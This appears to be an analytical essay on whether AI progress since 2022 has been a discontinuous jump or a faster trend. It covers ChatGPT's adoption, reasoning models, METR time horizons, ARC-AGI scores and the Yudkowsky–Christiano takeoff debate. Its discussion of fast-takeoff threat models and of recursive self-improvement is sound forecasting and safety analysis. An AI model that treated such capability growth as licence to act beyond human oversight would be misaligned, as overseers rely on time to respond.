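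The programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives a figure of 800 million monthly users for November 2025, but other reports give the same number as a weekly count. By September 2026 the reported figure was 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people in the world. If all three later figures are weekly, the number of users doubled about every eight months between 2023 and 2025, and growth then slowed to a pace that would double it in about seventeen months.

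ChatGPT had no users before its launch, so the years-of-progress method doesn't apply to its user count. A broader measure would be the number of people using OpenAI's language models in any form, but the result depends almost entirely on whether earlier growth is treated as linear or exponential. If the number rose linearly from zero in May 2020 to a million in May 2022, the 100 million users of January 2023 came nearly 200 years early. If it instead grew exponentially from the "tens of thousands" of developers in March 2021 to the same million in May 2022, the 100 million came only 9 to 19 months early, taking "tens of thousands" to mean between 20,000 and 90,000.

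The exponential trend is the more natural choice for a young product, but the data are poor. They mix developers, subscribers and users, and there are too few points to establish a firm trend. The jump in use was certainly abrupt for the people running the service, but it is weak evidence about whether AI progress is discontinuous.

### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI's own staff did not foresee how the public would react to ChatGPT. Roose reports that in mid-November 2022 an executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, which confused some of them. Earlier that autumn, OpenAI had shelved the idea of a chatbot in favour of more specialised products, but it returned to the idea when those products failed to catch on inside the company. Willison quotes an interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled, "None of us were that enamored by it."

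Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on the podcast that Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before ChatGPT's release. Sutskever thought perhaps five of the answers were acceptable, and the company was still deciding whether to launch.

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT had at least a million users before the week was over. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that on the first day he wondered whether the user dashboard was broken. On the third he was sure that interest would die off, and on the fourth he thought ChatGPT would change the world. Several weeks later Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the company's Christmas party that the excitement would fade.

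The launch post from 2022 supports these stories. In it, OpenAI called the release a "research preview" and invited feedback through a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credit. Some of the stories come from interviews given years later, and they may exaggerate how modest the beginning was because that makes the success more impressive.

The demand for ChatGPT surprised OpenAI's staff. They already knew what the model could do, and many found it unremarkable because they worked with it every day. In one of the interviews Willison quotes, OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal said that she and her colleagues forget how surprising the models can be to the outside world. Knowing in detail how capabilities were improving did not help them predict usage even a week ahead. Their surprise is therefore poor evidence of a jump in capability, and so is the surprise of people who had never used a language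 model.

### Press and investors

GPT-3 had already drawn a lot of press coverage and public attention after its release in 2020, according to Thompson. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021), about the end of the waiting list, called it the world's best-known AI model for reading and writing. In March 2022, a commenter in a forum discussion of OpenAI's new editing features tried GPT-3 for a few minutes and admitted to being "a little bit frightened".

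ChatGPT brought attention from people who had never followed AI. Chen's parents, who had not heard of OpenAI, used to ask him to work for Google, but they stopped after the launch. The cartoon *South Park* made an episode about the chatbot. By late January 2023, Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* was calling it "the world's hottest technology". Within two weeks, MIT Technology Review was describing a $10 billion deal between OpenAI and Microsoft, which was already building the technology into Office and Bing. The magazine also announced that "peak ChatGPT" had arrived, but the number of users later grew by more than a billion.

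Reports like these place the sudden rise in attention in the winter of 2022–23, but they don't measure its size. Calculating how many years of earlier progress it equaled would require a monthly count that starts before GPT-3, such as the number of news stories about language models. Investors and governments would each need a separate count, because a newspaper can respond within a day while a parliament may take years. The reports also cover the press and business far more than governments. Even so, they leave little doubt that public interest rose much faster than capability that winter. The models available through the API had improved over the previous year without causing comparable excitement.

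### A threshold of usability

Language models had been improving for at least two and a half years before ChatGPT, but people had to sign up as developers to use them. When OpenAI removed that barrier, the public saw all of the improvement at once. ChatGPT's sudden success resembles the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, when years of gradual improvement in aircraft appeared as a single jump in the record.

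Yudkowsky had described a similar threshold in 2021, using two versions of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said the first version foreshadowed the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. Researchers who used those methods could therefore see a sudden change in practice, even though both versions came from the same line of work. However, the second AlphaFold was much more accurate than the first, whereas ChatGPT drew a mass audience with only a small improvement in the underlying model.

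The threshold for ChatGPT is also harder to identify than the one for transatlantic flight, where the width of the ocean fixed the range that a plane needed. Chen argued that no single level of capability makes a model useful for everyone, because people need different things from it. If he is right, use should have grown gradually as models improved. It grew suddenly because OpenAI removed several obstacles on the same day, including the price, the developer account and much of the need for careful prompts. ChatGPT's popularity also attracted more users. John Schulman, another of its creators, remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots.

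VentureBeat covered ChatGPT's launch together with text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback. OpenAI offered text-davinci-003 through its API, and only ChatGPT became a mass product. ChatGPT also had extra training on dialogue, but its free web page was probably the difference that mattered most to people who had never heard of an API.

OpenAI could have crossed this threshold earlier. Alcock and Brown needed a better aeroplane than anyone had in 1903, whereas OpenAI built a chat page in about two weeks once it had decided to release one. This fits poorly with AI Impacts' example of the fast gun, in which manufacturers know where the valuable threshold lies. OpenAI had a suitable model for much of 2022 and was already selling similar ones, but it did not realise how many people wanted a chatbot. Yudkowsky's doubt that companies reliably notice such opportunities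 looks reasonable here. However, OpenAI missed this one for months rather than years, and it only involved offering an existing model in a more usable form. It doesn't show that companies overlook equally easy ways to make their models much more capable.

### Would people notice a gradual takeoff?

Christiano predicted in 2018 that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where "probably everyone is already freaking out". In September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT, Yudkowsky answered this in his comments on Christiano's essay.

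One of Yudkowsky's examples was the attacks of 11 September 2001. Somebody can fly large planes into several buildings and kill 3,000 people without anybody first flying a small plane into one building and killing 100. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised to learn of some smaller precursor, but that the world's reaction was still discontinuous. Newspapers had not run a story a tenth as big the year before. He argued that a process can be continuous in every physical detail without looking smooth to the people it affects.

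He also doubted that alarm would lead to sensible action. Covid spread in fairly predictable waves and people did in a sense panic, but he complained that regulators kept to their leisurely pace and that rich countries were not scrambling to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. He called this a general comment on Christiano's essay, not an argument about takeoff speed.

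ChatGPT's rise fits the comparison with 2001 fairly well. GPT-3 was a precursor with most of the same technology, and Yudkowsky had remarked that it "isn't transforming society because it's not over the social-transformation threshold". Besides chimps and humans, he gave the example of Bitcoin, saying that no cryptocurrency a year earlier had used nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. GPT-3 had about a million subscribers, which is well short of a tenth of ChatGPT's users in January 2023 and closer to 1%. However, that figure leaves out everyone who used GPT-3 through one of the 300 applications, and user counts are a poor measure of the economic impact that mattered to Christiano.

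Yudkowsky similarly wrote that a slightly worse AI may exist, but it often isn't the one whose exciting results persuade a board to put $100 million into building something larger. Microsoft's deal was a hundred times that size, and reports of it came after ChatGPT's success, more than two years after GPT-3. This timing doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the deal, but it suggests that a surge of attention can lead to more investment, and so to faster progress, even if the system that attracted the attention was only a small technical advance.

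Gradualists can reply that the surge came early. Christiano predicted that people would be alarmed *before* the most powerful systems appeared, and his prediction doesn't require the alarm to grow smoothly. ChatGPT was far weaker than AGI when it caught the public's attention in 2022 and, according to Chen, had just given poor answers to about half of Sutskever's questions. People have since had almost four years to use its successors and argue about them, a period that the brain-in-a-box scenario doesn't include.

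The sudden rise in public attention counts in the gradualists' favour, but it is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky. He had allowed that weaker systems might exist for a few years before AGI. If GPT-3 was one of them, he wrote, the clock had "already started for all the good it does". He and Christiano disagreed on this point about whether people would use the time well, which can't be determined from the number of ChatGPT users.

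The delay between capability and attention weakens the hope that a slow takeoff would give governments time to respond. Thirty months passed between GPT-3's release and ChatGPT's. If governments took that long to notice what was driving a four-year doubling of world output, they would have eighteen months left before the doubling was complete. A delay that long is less likely now that so many people use AI and follow the news about it. But they have experience only with the systems that developers have released. In the winter of 2022–23, the public was reacting to GPT-3.5 while OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4.

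## Reasoning models: a jump or a faster trend

For more than a year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the best language models improved slowly. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as Epoch AI calculated it from data up to December 2025, rose only from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 130.0 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The full o1 followed on 17 December and scored 142.3, which the trend from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not have reached until early 2028.

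This makes o1 the strongest candidate since 2022 for a jump in general capability. But a jump and a faster trend look alike for the first few months, and telling them apart requires results from later models.

### How reasoning models work

An ordinary chatbot starts answering immediately and uses about the same computation on every token, however hard the question is. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, in which it can try a method, detect a mistake and start again. It can therefore use more inference-time compute, the computation used while answering, on harder problems.

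Researchers already knew two ways of getting better answers from extra computation. In chain-of-thought prompting, which became popular in 2022, the user asks the model to write out its working. The other method is to have the model answer the same question many times. If each attempt is right with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 40% chance of finding the answer in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. But someone still has to recognise the right answer. If they have no way to check, they can choose the most common answer, which works only if no wrong answer comes up more often than the right one.

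OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to produce useful chains of steps. The model attempts a problem repeatedly, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, but the problems need answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and programming. The method is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

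When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported results on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000. A thousand times as much computation added 19 points, or about 6 for each tenfold increase. OpenAI's graphs for o1 showed accuracy rising roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation, both in training and in answering. Each further gain of the same size takes about ten times as much computation as the last, so a developer can't get far ahead just by running a model for longer on each problem.

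Teaching a model to reason, however, took little extra computation at first. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an ordinary model, V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, less than a month later. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1's extra training added only about 18% to the computation that DeepSeek had used for V3. That training raised the ECI score from 133.1 to 139.7, about as much as the best non-reasoning models were gaining in a year.

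AI Impacts had argued that developers would not leave an easy improvement unused for long. Chain-of-thought prompting had been public for more than two years before o1, and several well-funded companies were competing, but nobody had released a model trained the way o1 was. If easy, overlooked methods can cause jumps even in competitive fields, o1 should show one.

### How far ahead of the trend o1 was

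The ECI record rose 4.2 points in the 1.27 years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.3 points a year. o1-preview came out 0.23 years later and scored 5.2 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 1.6 years, so o1-preview was about 1.4 years ahead of the trend. By the same calculation, o1 was about 3.2 years ahead.

These figures depend heavily on where the trend starts.

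| Earlier trend | Points a year | o1-preview: years ahead | o1: years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores of September 2026 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores of December 2025 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI's fitted line, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

GPT-4 is a poor place to start the trend because it was itself a step up. It scored 7 points more than GPT-3.5, which had held the record for a year, and Epoch AI found dramatic improvements on the important benchmarks of the time. A trend that starts at a high point and covers the slow period after it makes the next advance look like a jump. Starting in March 2022 reduces o1's lead over the trend to just under two years, and starting a few months earlier reduces it to one year. The early scores are very uncertain,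 though, with a 90% interval of 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5.

Even GPT-4's score is too uncertain to give a firm answer. In its September 2026 edition, Epoch AI puts the score at 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If the score was 120.8, the record rose by 7.3 points a year before o1, and o1 came only about 1.3 years early. If it was 130.1, the record did not rise at all between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that trend would never have reached o1's score.

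The forum post *General capability* raises a more basic doubt about whether points on the index are equal steps. It compares the ECI with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The statistical model behind the index determines how far apart two scores are. Converting points to years removes the unit but still assumes that a point at 140 represents the same gain in capability as a point at 128.

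The size of the jump also depends on what counts as one advance. AI Impacts compares each record with the one before it, and the record before o1 belonged to o1-mini, which scored slightly higher than o1-preview, released the same day. Based on the scores as of September 2026, o1-mini was just under two years ahead of the trend since GPT-4. Measured against a trend that includes o1-mini, o1 was only about seven months ahead. As with the DeepMind Go programs, the largest estimate comes from counting a series of systems as a single leap.

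A single release counted as a sign of discontinuity if it delivered two years' worth of progress at once. At the pace since 2024, 15 points a year, the threshold is 30 points, and o1 was less than 13 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the slower pace between GPT-4 and Claude, the threshold is only about 6 points, which o1 passes if its September and December releases are counted together and narrowly misses otherwise. Since the result depends on which reasonable starting point one chooses for the trend, o1 is a borderline case. It falls far short of the ten-year threshold on all of these trends except those that assume almost no progress after GPT-4.

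### A step and a steeper slope

Models released after o1 show that it began a period of faster progress. In its first analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to 17 record scores between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit bends on 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. In repeat analyses on random resamples of the data, the bent line beat a single straight line 90% of the time by one standard criterion and about 80% by another.

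April 2024 is five months before o1-preview, and the 90% interval for the date of the bend, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before that release. If these dates are right, reasoning models did not start the acceleration. But the fit probably dates the change too early if scores actually stepped up in late 2024. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, and connected lines can follow a step only by starting to climb before it.

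Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped this requirement. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. The measures were the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models had a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

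The lines that Epoch AI fitted to data up to September 2026 show the size of the step. On the day o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. The difference of about 4.7 points was equal to nine months of progress at the old rate or four months at the new one. After that, the reasoning record rose by 14 points a year and the record for other models by about 6. By September 2026 the reasoning line was about 20 points above where the older line would have been, and the original step accounted for less than a quarter of that gap.

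The individual scores show a similar pattern. The top of Epoch AI's 90% band for the next record-breaking non-reasoning model in September 2024 was almost 138, so both o1-preview and o1-mini fell within the band. In December, o1 scored 3.5 points above the top of the band.

Reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster trend, but the faster trend mattered far more. Christiano expected progress to speed up as AI became more useful, and he thought competition would keep single steps small. The jump was worth less than a year of progress, and two years of faster progress followed. That fits his expectation much better than it fits a leap to a new level.

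Epoch AI doesn't claim to have found the exact shape of the curve. Several curves that steepen gradually predicted the scores almost as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI had earlier acknowledged that real accelerations might be more continuous than its single breakpoint. It also points out that, within a few months, developers used more computation for answering, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning. The data can't separate the effects of these changes.

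The acceleration was also not clearly general. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted the results best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Still, these results don't show a sharp break on many different measures at once, which was one of the signs of a discontinuity.

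Yudkowsky had said it would favour his view if language models stopped improving with size and needed a new design. Non-reasoning models kept improving, which weakens the case that the slow year after GPT-4 was such a limit and that reasoning was the new design that overcame it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025, higher than the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers also built reasoning models by further training existing language models, as DeepSeek did with V3. Whether that counts as a new design depends on the distinction that Yudkowsky declined to explain.

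### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is a partly independent check, because it measures whether AI agents can complete whole tasks instead of how many exam questions they get right. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For each AI model, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of completing a task to the time people needed, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

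o1 hardly stands out on this measure. In METR's original figures, which Epoch AI reproduces, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of 18.7 minutes in June 2024. At a doubling time of 196 days, the record would have been 25 minutes by September, and o1-preview reached 22. Six weeks later, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 29.6 minutes. The trend then implied 36 minutes for mid-December, and o1 reached 39. That three-minute gap is far smaller than o1's confidence interval, which runs from 18 to 84 minutes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for o1 and o1-preview METR had also slightly modified the software that lets models act as agents.

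The change was larger for OpenAI, whose November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored only 9.2 minutes, less than half of o1-preview's figure. Anthropic had already reached a similar level on these tasks by other means, so OpenAI's jump raised the overall record only a little.

The time horizon did grow faster in the following months. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January 2026 after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

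| Models included | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks | Yearly growth with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The acceleration appears with both sets of tasks, but its size depends on the set. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend steeper, even though the models themselves did not change. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

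The uncertainty is large even without that change. For models since 2023, the 95% interval for the new doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure, which rests on fewer models and a shorter period. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Later readings of the trend give a doubling time longer than 89 days. Newsroom America describes METR's chart as showing a doubling every four months, which would mean growth of about eight times a year.

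On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that this lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, from about 14.5 hours to 12. At an 89-day doubling time, that reduction equals only 24 days of progress, so the mistake can't explain the change in doubling time from seven months to about four.

A bigger problem is that the tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the strongest models. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a time horizon of about 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tasks could not have shown a sudden jump from 16 hours to 200 that spring. After the first months of 2026, the lack of a visible jump in the time horizon is therefore weak evidence for the gradualists.

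In November 2026, METR published new measurements that include much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on judgement than on programming. For example, METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

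Garfinkel described this unevenness, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems should produce it. Another measurement suggests that the steeper slope depends on how long models can work through a problem. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. Recent models such as GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon had doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But if abilities without written reasoning have improved slowly and steadily, much of the recent acceleration probably comes from reasoning and the tools that agents use.

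The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's trend is misleading about useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares it with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. METR also warns that real jobs are messier than its tasks, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically. Naam's comparison is a reason to doubt that the steeper slope matters much outside such tests, and it isn't evidence of a hidden jump.

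### The pace since 2025

If reinforcement learning had given developers a single burst of easy gains, progress should have slowed once they had used up those gains. By mid-2025, they had less room to increase reinforcement learning cheaply. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, took about a tenth as much computation as the model's original training. A slide at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July implied that the two amounts were equal for that model. At that level, a developer could no longer increase reinforcement learning tenfold without greatly increasing its total spending.

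Progress continued at about the same pace anyway. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the best ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 15 points a year, and Astra scored within a point of the line Epoch AI had drawn through earlier reasoning models.

In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a new record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026). The line gives about 168 for that date, so the model was about five months ahead of it, at the very top of the 90% band. If the score is comparable with the earlier ones, the record has risen by about 19 points a year since GPT-5.

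Recent scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) may not be comparable with earlier ones, because Epoch AI has changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the change. If the new method spreads scores further apart, recent models would gain more points per year even if progress had not sped up. One high score is also not enough to show whether the slope has changed again.

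METR found stronger evidence of a second acceleration when Anthropic gave it access to internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes unreleased models. METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

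The question of a jump or a faster trend came up again with Claude Mythos. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue along a steeper line.

One company can also progress faster by catching up with its competitors. By Epoch AI's September scores, Anthropic's best public model was 3 points behind OpenAI's at the end of September 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic's best score had risen 15.6 points, while the overall record had risen 12.5. Part of Anthropic's acceleration therefore came from catching up with OpenAI and taking the lead, and the rest may show up in the overall record later.

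### How quickly rivals caught up

OpenAI's lead over other developers was another sign of a discontinuity. In Epoch AI's scores, which the table uses, o1 is at 142.7, and its release in December 2024 put OpenAI 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other company. At the rate non-reasoning models were improving, the others would have needed more than a year to close that gap, but they copied the method and closed it much sooner.

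| Developer | First model to score higher than o1 | Score | Months after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 5.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 146.9 | 6.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 144.8 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 145.0 | 9.4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 152.6 | 15.7 |

DeepSeek-R1, the best-known case of a rival catching up, overtook o1-preview and o1-mini about four months after their release. It was still 3 points behind the full o1, which DeepSeek took more than nine months to pass. That delay is near the middle of the usual range for Chinese developers. Epoch AI found that they have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps between 4 and 14 months.

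The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's finding that the top model on the ECI changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks. o1 stayed there for just over three months, longer than any other model except GPT-4.

These figures somewhat overstate the competition, because a company often breaks its own record. Epoch AI's September table lists 17 record-holders after GPT-4, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, and only nine of them took the record from a different developer. OpenAI held it for about seven months in 2025 with four successive models, and no developer since GPT-4 has held it for much longer.

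GPT-4 came closest to being a lone leader. By the September scores, no model from outside OpenAI matched it for 352 days, though uncertainty in its score means the true gap could have been longer or shorter. In 2023, far fewer companies could train a model of that size. Later leads were much shorter as more companies invested, which is what one would expect from Christiano's argument about crowded fields.

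Different companies can also lead in different subjects. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored highest on Epoch AI's mathematics index, at 170, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. On another index, run by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

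All these comparisons use release dates, which can hide a company's internal lead. OpenAI published results for the full o1 in September 2024, three months before customers could use it. Google took between six and seven months to match it counting from that date, rather than three and a half counting from release. In October 2026, Anthropic's unreleased models were advanced enough that METR estimated the company's speed-up at 1.9, rather than the 1.7 Anthropic had published. A company could therefore be several months ahead without this showing in any public ranking, although its rivals may also have unreleased models.

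## Large jumps on single benchmarks and in cyber skills

An index that combines many tests can hide a jump in a single subject. On some tests, the best score has risen from almost zero to almost full marks in little more than a year. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. Any discontinuity since 2022 is most likely to show up in results like these.

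### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per task. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 an unreleased version of o3, OpenAI's second reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

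The jump is much smaller when every kind of system is counted. In a 2020 competition, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written rules solved about 20% of the tasks. The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, reached up to 32%, and a hybrid of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an evolutionary search reached 53%, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. The best result had therefore been rising by about 7 points a year, which puts o3's cheaper result three years ahead of the trend and its more expensive result four to five years ahead.

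That is still a large jump for one test, but the comparison is rough because the systems ran on different sets of tasks with different limits on computation. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. ARC Prize also reported that a large ensemble of competition entries that used little computation could score 81% on its private tasks. On the broader ECI, o3 hardly stands out. By Epoch AI's figures, the version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 4.4 points more than o1 had four months earlier, a rate of about 13 points a year.

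ARC Prize released a harder test of the same kind, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a top AI score of 0.50% at release, although people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model on 24 July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

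### Two scores for the same model

Many reports gave Astra's score as 99.9%. Both figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which tested the model on the same games with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game and carries out the moves it chooses.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface. The model can write notes to itself, but the harness discards its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and summarises long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. With the Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best Standard result.

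Earlier models had also done much better with more memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's official 7.8%. That mixes the improvement in the model with the improvement in its memory. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

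The 99.9% score is real and suggests that the first ARC-AGI-3 scores understated what models could do at the time. But the later score in the series that began at 0.50% is 62.7%.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems, and its hardest tier, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

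The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for a correct solution if the official answer is wrong, so the corrections may have raised scores. But they can explain only a little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original problems impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would have meant about 9% on the rest.

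### Why new tests seem to fall suddenly

A test score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so equal steps in percentage points don't represent equal amounts of progress. One common correction is to convert scores to logits:

logit = ln(score / (100% − score))

A score of 50% is 0 on this scale, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Going from 1% to 2.7% is therefore an increase of about one unit, as is going from 50% to 73%. The table applies the formula to scores with the Standard harness. The 1.5% comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*.

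| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-3 score | Logit | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | −5.3 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | −4.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July | 7.8% | −2.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | 0.5 | 1.4 |

In percentage points, Astra's gain over Opus 5 was more than thirty times as large as the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. In logits, the four steps are similar in size, and the largest makes up less than a third of the total gain.

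The choice of scale also changes the size of the jump in years. If someone had extended the March-to-June trend, Opus 5 would have been about six years ahead of it in July when measured in percentage points, but only about six months ahead in logits. Two scores are far too few to establish a trend, and ARC Prize changed its standard prompt when it tested Opus 4.8 and did not retest the earlier models. But the example shows that a large lead in years can mean little when scores start near zero.

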